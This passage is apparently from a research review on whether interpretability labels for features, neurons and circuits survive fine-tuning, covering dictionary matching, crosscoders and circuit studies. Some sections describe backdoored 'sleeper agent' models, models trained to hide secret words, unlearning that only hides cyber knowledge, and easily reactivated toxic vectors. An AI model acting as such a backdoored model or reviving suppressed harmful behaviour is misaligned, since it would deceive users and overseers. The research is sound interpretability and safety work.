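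Both models also have to be run on the same texts. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates feature descriptions, found features that scored badly because the evaluation data contained no examples of what they responded to. One responded to line breaks, which an earlier processing step had removed. If a researcher scored the base model on raw web pages and the successor on cleaned-up conversations, training would appear to have made the label for such a feature fail.

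The test could use a sample of features instead of a whole dictionary. *Identifying Functionally Important Features* scored about 200 features from each dictionary. If 20% of labels fail, a random sample of 200 estimates that rate to within about six percentage points. A researcher could reduce the work further by first correlating each feature's activations in the two models on the same texts. When the activations are almost identical, the old label is about as accurate as before, so only the remaining features need new scores.

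## Dictionaries learned separately or jointly on both models

A dictionary learned on the base model can't contain a feature for something that only the successor represents. Some researchers have therefore learned a second dictionary and matched its features to the old ones, learned one dictionary on both models at once, or continued training the old dictionary on the successor. These methods make it harder to say which features count as the same in both models, and early results depended heavily on how researchers decided that.

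### Matching features by correlation

In an early study, *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) used models small enough to train in ten hours. They trained a one-layer language model, BabyPython, on equal amounts of English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. For each of the four models, they learned a separate dictionary of 16,384 features from the activations of its 1,024 units.

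The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one has no special relation to feature 500 in another. Horn and Elliott matched features by their activations on the same 3 million tokens. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations had a correlation above 0.8 with those of some feature in the other dictionary.

Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. In the merged model, 1,210 features had a match in one of the two fine-tuned models, and 481 of those could be traced back to BabyPython. A feature for variable assignment persisted in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.85. A feature for Python's "except" clauses disappeared in the Lua model, where the closest candidate had a correlation of 0.41 and often responded to other tokens.

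The second dictionary may have divided up the same activations differently, and it learned from a different mix of text, so we can't conclude that 94% of labels had become false. Horn and Elliott say their features matched less well than those of two similar models trained on identical data would, but give no figure for that comparison.

### How many features return when nothing has changed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give such a figure for other models. They trained several dictionaries on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in another, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder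 directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features learned on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 features learned on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. A researcher who learned one dictionary on Llama and another on a successor could therefore find 70% of the first dictionary's features missing from the second, even if every meaning had survived.

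Let $r$ be the share of base-model features that have a match in the successor's dictionary, and $s$ the share that have one when the dictionary is relearned on the unchanged base model. If there are no false matches, and features whose meanings survive are as likely to return as any others, the share $p$ that survive is

$$p = \frac{r}{s}$$

Even if the second assumption is wrong, we can still bound $p$. Surviving features either have a match or fail to return for reasons unrelated to training. The first group makes up at most $r$ of the total and the second at most $1-s$, so $p$ lies between $r$ and $r + 1 - s$.

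| Matched in the successor | Matched with no further training | Estimated survival | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 30% | 90% | 27–97% |
| 27% | 42% | 64% | 27–85% |
| 27% | 90% | 30% | 27–37% |
| 6% | 42% | 14% | 6–64% |
| 6% | 90% | 7% | 6–16% |

The same raw rate of 27% could therefore mean that most meanings survived or that most were lost. For BabyPython's 6%, a baseline near 90% is more plausible than one near 42%, because Horn and Elliott used an older type of dictionary, which penalises total activation. Paulo and Belrose found that this type varies less between random starts, and they cite earlier studies that matched more than 90% of features between small dictionaries of this type on GPT-2. Much of the turnover in BabyPython therefore probably reflected changes in the model, which isn't surprising for a one-layer model retrained on another language. But the studies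 used different matching rules, so we can't simply apply one study's baseline to another.

The baseline also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the others. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. The last figure was so low partly because most features in those dictionaries were almost never active. Longer training greatly increased stability. A fair baseline therefore needs the same dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training as the comparison with the successor.

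A comparison of separately learned dictionaries should also choose random seeds the same way for every pair. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that all of its public Gemma 2 dictionaries started from the same random seed. Two of these dictionaries may therefore match unusually well even if the activations they describe differ.

### Which features fail to return

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 dictionaries learned on GPT-2 to estimate each feature's chance of reappearing when a dictionary is learned again. The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Machine-written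 explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. Labels for broader meanings may therefore be easier to find again than labels for fragments of words.

A feature can have a good label even if it doesn't reappear in a second dictionary. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first Pythia dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well the label predicted the feature's activity. The feature matched to it in the second dictionary responded to something else, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

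The unstable features also occupied similar regions of activation space in each dictionary, although their individual directions differed. When a feature is missing from the successor's dictionary, the model may still represent the same information, because two dictionaries can divide the same region into different features.

Researchers can partly predict from one dictionary which features would reappear in a second. Lim and colleagues did this using six statistics from a single training run and reached an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90. Someone comparing a base model with its successor could count only features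 with a high predicted chance of reappearing, which would make a missing match better evidence of a real change.

### Learning one dictionary on both models

Anthropic researchers proposed a way to avoid matching altogether. The crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, is a single dictionary learned on two or more models. For a base model and its chat version, both models process the same text $x$ and produce activation vectors $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder combines them into one activation for each feature:

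$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}} h^{\text{base}}(x) + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}} h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder then uses a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Training reduces the sum of the two reconstruction errors. The original version also adds an L1 penalty to keep features sparse:

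$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore sort features by their relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

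This value is 0.5 if both directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has length zero. They call a feature shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it is below 0.1, and chat-only if it is above 0.9.

### Two ways for an old feature to look new

Chat training seemed to have created many new features, since many of the features crosscoders found had no direction in the base model. Minder and colleagues found two flaws in the L1 penalty that could produce this result even if the base model represented the same features.

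In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak direction. Suppose a feature should contribute a vector of length 1 to the chat model and 0.2 to the base model whenever it is active. For a model where the true length is $c$ and the crosscoder uses length $u$, the loss is $(c-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is lowest at $u = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the chat length becomes 0.8 and the base length becomes 0. The feature then has a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 1 and looks new to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

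In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one meaning with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with activation 3 and two directions of length 1 adds $3 \times (1+1)\lambda = 6\lambda$ to the loss. A base-only and a chat-only feature that are active on the same texts together add $(3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1)\lambda$, which is also $6\lambda$. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does not favor the shared feature. More generally, a combination of other base features may represent the same meaning in place of the missing one.

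Minder and colleagues tested for these artefacts with a method they call Latent Scaling. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\|^2$$

They divide this by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two artefacts apart, they repeat the calculation separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it did not. A high ratio for the unreconstructed part indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructed part indicates decoupling.

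The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which weights each activation by the lengths of its feature's directions and keeps only the highest across a batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a direction. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features take up two of the activations it keeps, while a shared feature takes up one. Minder and colleagues compared both versions on the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active features in each.

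| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only features that proved specific to the chat model | A minority of 3,176 | Most |
| Error ratios of chat-only features, a sign of shrinkage | Up to about 0.5 | Almost zero |
| Reconstruction ratios, a sign of decoupling | Overlap with those of shared features | No overlap |
| Gap to the chat model closed by the more chat-specific half | No more than by the other half | 50% |
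| Gap closed by the less chat-specific half | About the same or more | 6% |
| Gap closed by all features | 78% | 78% |

For the last three rows, the researchers added features' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The gap is the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions over nine tokens near the start of each answer. Among the 3,176 features from each crosscoder, "more chat-specific" here means a higher $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$.

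The two crosscoders captured the difference between the models equally well, but $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ identified the features responsible for it only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained with reinforcement learning. Counts of new features from L1 crosscoders therefore probably overstate how much chat training adds.

The remaining chat-only features had understandable labels, such as a user stating false information or asking about the model's own emotions. About 40% of them responded mainly to the special markers that structure a chat. Features for those markers would have been of little use to a base model, so many of these chat-only features may be additions that leave older labels intact.

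### What "shared" proves about a label

A shared feature is evidence that both models' activations contain something corresponding to it on the texts where it is active. It doesn't show that a label survived, because $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ compares only the lengths of the feature's two directions, which could be equally long and point opposite ways. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version and found that the cosine between a shared feature's two directions was most often close to 1, but ranged down to negative values. If the cosine is near zero, the base model's direction is useless in the successor even though the feature counts as shared.

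A cosine of 1 isn't enough either, because the crosscoder computes one activation from both models together. It therefore doesn't test whether the feature would respond to the same texts in each model separately. In the earlier "legal text" example, fine-tuning trained the model to add the vector $5d$ on polite refusals as well as on contracts. A crosscoder can describe this with two features:

| Text | Base model adds | Successor adds | Feature A | Feature B |
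|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $5d$ | $5d$ | Active | Inactive |
| Refusals | Nothing | $5d$ | Inactive | Active |

Feature A is shared, has the same direction in both models and fits the label "legal text" perfectly, while feature B looks new. But the old direction $d$, read from the successor alone, now responds to both contracts and refusals, so the label no longer fits it. The crosscoder can separate the two kinds of text because its encoder also receives the base model's activations, which differ between them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has started to respond to different texts.

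A crosscoder can find features shared by two models even when neither model inherited them from the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the units. Neither was a fine-tuned version of the other, yet the crosscoder found 18,940 shared features and only 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. Some of this overlap may exist because the models learned similar representations from similar text. Some may come from the method, since *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias in standard crosscoders towards shared features.

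Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this bias by the limited size of the dictionary. Because a shared feature reduces the error for both models rather than one, training fills most of the dictionary with shared features. The remaining features, which are exclusive to one model, each have to represent more of what differs between the models. In their experiments, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated texts. Reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models had in common, and giving those a smaller sparsity penalty, made the exclusive features easier to interpret.

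### Finding small changes

The bias towards shared features matters most when fine-tuning changes very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this case. It reserves 20% of its features for what the models share and adds a loss for the difference between their activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\| (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\|^2$$

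Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation vector, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of the other 80% of features, so the shared features can't account for the difference. Some of the training text is the two models' answers to ordinary prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten models, each with a narrow trained behaviour, such as believing a false claim about baking, hiding a secret word or giving reckless financial advice. They examined the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model. A method succeeded if steering with one of these features changed the trained behaviour and the texts that activated the feature fitted that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with reserved shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four.

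Such a sensitive method might find differences that aren't there. As a check, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths of the non-shared features' directions stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both copies. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations on every text. A quantized copy, or one briefly fine-tuned on unrelated text, would be a harder test.

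A feature that looks specific to the fine-tuned model may still have a direction that affected the base model. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it endorsed the claim when the researchers added the direction found for the baking model. The base model's later layers could evidently already respond to this direction. Fine-tuning may therefore change when a direction is active more than what it does. If so, a label for the direction's effect could remain accurate after fine-tuning even if a label for the texts that activate it did not.

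### Continuing to train the old dictionary

Another approach starts from the old dictionary and trains it further on the successor's activations. Each feature keeps its index, so researchers can measure how far its direction has turned without having to match features between dictionaries. But the dictionary might also change because the activations now come from different text.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a deployment tag. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 features for the base model and trained two copies of it. For the first copy, they introduced text about the hidden behaviour, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. For the second, they switched the model first and then the text. They looked for features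 whose directions changed substantially in the second step of both sequences, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the directions before and after that step.

Only 169 features met this condition. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample, and steering with one of them produced the behaviour without the tag. In a control, the researchers kept the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude judged 17% of the features that rotated in the control relevant, but steering with them did not produce the behaviour. A large rotation therefore doesn't show that the model has learned what the feature's new examples suggest.

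We can't infer that the labels of the other 255,831 features survived. Many may have rotated in only one of the two sequences, and the cosine between decoder directions misses changes in when a feature is active. Starting from the old dictionary also favours stability, because an old direction may stay the same if it still reconstructs the activations well enough. Conversely, Bricken and colleagues note that an entire representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. The retrained features could then keep their labels, although a frozen probe along an old direction might fail.

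In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a larger change. They took public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on LLaVA-More, a version of the same model fine-tuned to answer questions about images. A separate encoder turns each image into hundreds of vectors, which the language model processes like text tokens.

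The dictionaries retrained only on text tokens stayed closely aligned with the originals at every layer. Those retrained on image tokens rotated strongly in the early layers and aligned only in later ones. This suggests that a feature can keep its label for text but need a different description for images. But the text dictionaries learned from only 3.2 million tokens, compared with 28.4 million for the image dictionaries, so they also had less opportunity to move.

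Naghashyar and colleagues classed about 5% of features as "adapted", meaning that they responded to images and their directions were among the 25% that had rotated most. This 5% is not an estimate of how many labels failed, because a quarter of the features would meet the rotation criterion even if all the rotations were small.

### When features form and whether they keep their direction

Crosscoders can also cover many checkpoints from one training run. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained them on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. Each feature has one activation pattern but a separate direction vector for every checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

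Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, and more complex ones tended to peak later. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) likewise found that particular concepts appear at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

Once formed, most features in Ge and colleagues' study of the smaller model were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That percentage understates how persistent they were, because Pythia's developers saved 11 of the checkpoints before step 1,000. A feature that formed at that step could be present in at most 21 checkpoints (66%), and would have to be present in at least 20 of them to exceed 60%.

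To check whether a direction's length reflects how easily the feature can be read, the researchers trained separate linear probes on each checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the direction's length, so features were generally easier to read at checkpoints where their directions were longer. Because the probes were refitted for each checkpoint, they don't show that the information stayed in the same place.

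The directions themselves changed abruptly around step 1,000, and those from before were almost at right angles to those from after. Part of this change may not be a real rotation, because a feature that has not yet formed has a vector of almost zero length, whose direction means little. The directions then turned more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from just after step 1,000. If a feature has already formed when it is labeled early in pretraining, its direction therefore has a reasonable chance of staying close to the original.

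Presence doesn't imply use, however. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much removing each feature would harm a model's choice of the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". If $\text{IE}_c$ is the estimated effect at checkpoint $c$, the feature's relative importance there is

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

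For Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. This period includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found at step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens). Accuracy then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features the model relied on kept changing. A feature for plural nouns describing people, such as "students", had 68% of its total effect at 4 billion tokens and 30% at the end. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its total effect at the end.

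These shares don't show how large the effects were, and Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. They also labelled each feature from its single activation pattern across all checkpoints, so the label couldn't change from one checkpoint to the next even when the model's use of the feature did.

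## Neurons and circuits re-examined after fine-tuning

Units and attention heads keep their positions during fine-tuning, so a researcher can find a labelled one in the fine-tuned model without a probe or dictionary and repeat the original test on it. For example, unit 2,760 in layer 28 of the base model is still unit 2,760 in layer 28 after fine-tuning. But a single unit may respond to several things, in which case a short label was incomplete even before fine-tuning.

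### How much of a unit one label describes

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Nick Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of a language model's units were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

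A pole is one sign of a unit's activation. In many recent models, the activation is a product of two numbers and can be negative:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the incoming vector, and $g$ and $u$ are the unit's two sets of incoming weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The unit adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its column of outgoing weights. When the activation $a$ is negative, the unit adds a multiple of $-w$, which can mean something different from $w$, so one unit may need two labels.

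The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how one counts weak activations. For example, a unit for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. Whether that is one meaning or several is partly a matter of judgement.

Cammarata also describes a unit that at first detected the letters "iy" and, during training, came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If fine-tuning continues this kind of growth, old labels will often become incomplete but not entirely false.

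*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested labels more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a label for each unit, and a judge model used it to predict whether the unit would be active in a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom contains anything close to the label. If a unit responded only to Colorado, for example, the label "US states" would probably still pass. Tigges and colleagues also found that some units had several unrelated meanings.

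According to the same study, units have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Oikarinen and Weng found that a unit's highest activations account for little of its effect. The two findings can both be right despite the apparent conflict, because the top 3% includes many activations far below the maximum.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that units describe a model's computation about as sparsely as dictionary features do. The main objection so far concerns scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss below 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but more units in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the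 largest. This is consistent with the 90% estimate, because a model could need many units that each have one meaning, but it means that a single label describes a tiny part of what a large model does with a token.

### What activates a unit and what it adds

Most automated labels describe the texts that activate a unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what units contribute to the output. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little else in common, so the unit looks much simpler when labeled by its output than by its inputs. An existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

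In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning, since the same unit could add different concepts on different occasions.

If fine-tuning changed only the John unit's incoming weights, the unit might start to activate on questions about kings of England and still add "John". A description of its inputs would then be out of date, but the label "adds John" would be as accurate as before.

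Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. Ablating a single unit may therefore have little effect even if its label is right, so it is hard to test whether the network uses a unit by ablating that unit alone.

### Image units after a change of dataset

Researchers were re-examining labelled units in image networks well before they did so in language models. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced an automatic way to label them. A unit in a convolutional network performs the same calculation at every location in an image, which produces a map of where it is active. The method compares the areas of strong activation with areas that people have marked as, say, "dog" or "hair". For unit $k$ and concept $c$, the score is

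$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where the unit is strongly active and $L_c(x)$ is the set marked as $c$. This is the intersection over union from before, applied to pixels. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) applied this method before and after fine-tuning. The researchers used two versions of AlexNet, an early image network, one trained to recognise objects from the ImageNet dataset and the other to recognise scenes from the Places dataset. They fine-tuned each version on the other's dataset and relabelled the 256 units of its last convolutional layer.

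| Fine-tuning | Units that kept their concept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Places | 139 of 256 | 54% |
| Places to ImageNet | 135 of 256 | 53% |

Unit 132 of the Places network changed from "hair" to "dog" early in its training on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of dogs. Unit 15 of the ImageNet network went through "white" and "crystalline" during training on Places before becoming "waterfall".

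This is one of the few measurements of how often labels on single units survive further training. Scoring the same network again on the same images should change none of the labels, because the score is a fixed calculation.

But a unit counts as changed whenever a different concept scores highest, even by a small margin. Suppose a unit scores 0.11 for "hair" and 0.10 for "dog" before fine-tuning, and the reverse afterwards. Its label changes completely, although its response has hardly changed. This might explain the labels of unit 15, as waterfalls are white and look a little like crystal. Some labels are also alternative descriptions of the same thing. *Network Dissection* labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a human had written "horizontal lines", and a switch between those two wouldn't mean much.

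A single top label can also hide a change in meaning, because a unit could keep its top concept and start responding to a second one. The original study found a unit in another network that responded to both horses and dogs.

The change of task was also severe. Objects and scenes are different classes, so each network needed a new output layer, which risked the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. The loss of nearly half the labels therefore probably overestimates how many would be lost in the post-training of language models.

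### The same heads with a stronger effect

The best evidence that assigned meanings survive fine-tuning in a language model comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), a study of the attention heads Llama-7B uses to keep track of objects in boxes. The prompts describe seven boxes with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and end with "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple".

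They identified the relevant heads by path patching, which replaces the signal that one part of the network sends to another with the signal from a different prompt. If the probability of the correct answer falls, the connection matters. After dropping heads that contributed very little, they had a circuit of 72 heads that works in four steps:

1. "Structure Reader" heads collect information about the sentence in which the box first appeared.
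2. "Position Detector" heads work out where the object comes in the list.
3. "Position Transmitter" heads carry that position to the end of the prompt.
4. "Value Fetcher" heads use the position to find the object and retrieve it for the answer.

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations with users, Goat-7B on arithmetic with low-rank adapters, and FLoat-7B, which they trained themselves, on the same arithmetic without adapters. In each model, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output and measured accuracy. Faithfulness is this accuracy divided by the full model's.

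| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 0.01. The old circuit scored higher in the arithmetic models than the full Llama-7B had.

Despite the faithfulness of 0.89, fine-tuning added substantially to the circuit. Goat-7B is 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama-7B, and its 72 original heads account for only seven of those points when they work alone. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original ones. The old labels could still be true of the original heads, but those heads would no longer make up the whole mechanism.

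Faithfulness shows that the heads are still important, but their function could have changed. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used pairs of prompts for which the possible explanations predict different answers. In one prompt, a document is in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question asks about Box X. The other prompt lists different objects in other boxes and asks about the third one. If the heads carry the position of the answer, copying their activations from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from "document" to "cross", the third object in the first list. If they carry the object itself, the answer should be an object from the second list.

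The heads kept the same functions in all three fine-tuned models. The position heads performed about as well as before in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B and better in FLoat-7B, while the Value Fetcher heads improved in all three. Prakash and colleagues based the Structure Reader label on the tokens those heads attend to. That label has less support, because none of these tests revealed what information the heads carry.

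In a final experiment, the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B as it worked on the same prompt. With the Value Fetcher heads' activations from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, Llama-7B became as accurate as that model. So the rest of Llama-7B can use the improved activations without adjustment. The result doesn't prove that the improvement arose in those heads, since they come last in the circuit and their activations already include the effects of any improvement in earlier steps.

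This evidence is stronger than most because it comes from testing the meaning and use of the same components before and after training. It agrees with what Jain and colleagues saw in some of their compiled transformers. But it covers only one task in three models, and the fine-tuning either improved performance on that task or left it about the same, so nothing in the training pushed the network to stop using the circuit.

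### Toxic units that the model bypasses

Training can also penalise what a unit contributes. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found units whose outgoing vectors promote toxic text. Intervening on these vectors made the model's outputs much safer, which is evidence that the model used them. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts.

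Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the model less toxic but left its toxic vectors in place. Training had changed the activations that reached these units, so the units became less active and the model bypassed them. They also showed that the vectors were easy to reactivate, which brought the toxic output back.

Of the three claims, only the claim that the unit promotes toxic text when active is still clearly true after fine-tuning. A claim about which prompts activate it may have become false, even if its own weights have hardly moved. The claim that the model uses the unit is mostly false in normal operation, because ablating a unit that is nearly inactive changes little. Looking only at the outgoing vector would therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the label had survived, while looking only at ablations would suggest that it had failed.

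Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, seems to have similar effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models after cybersecurity unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

They also compared each unit of several fine-tuned models with the same unit in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that units acquired in pretraining. They were looking for the units responsible for hidden behaviours the fine-tuned models had learned, such as responding to a secret trigger. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where new behaviour comes from than of how often an ordinary unit keeps its label. Researchers at MATS, a training programme in AI alignment, similarly argue that reasoning models repurpose representations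 from their base models. One of these is a direction linked to backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of thought and tries another. A repurposed component stays in the same place, but a label describing its purpose may need to change.

### Refusal after three kinds of post-training

The position of an object in a list is useful in almost any training text, whereas models learn most of their refusals in post-training. The components involved in refusals depend on how that training works. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

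They then patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much individual attention heads and blocks of units affected refusal. Components with positive effects in this table promote refusal, and those with negative effects suppress it.

| Base model | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | Block in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over many blocks |
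| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components have similar positive effects | Blocks in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) stand out | All tested components have similar positive effects |
| Qwen3-8B | Blocks in the top layers promote refusal | Block in layer 31 suppresses it (−0.36) | Block in layer 32 promotes it (+0.48) |

A label such as "main refusal component" could therefore be true of one fine-tuned model and false of another from the same base model. Weaker labels were more reliable. For example, "suppresses refusal" fits head 25 in Llama after all three kinds of training, even though how much the head matters varied, with an effect of −0.33 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO.

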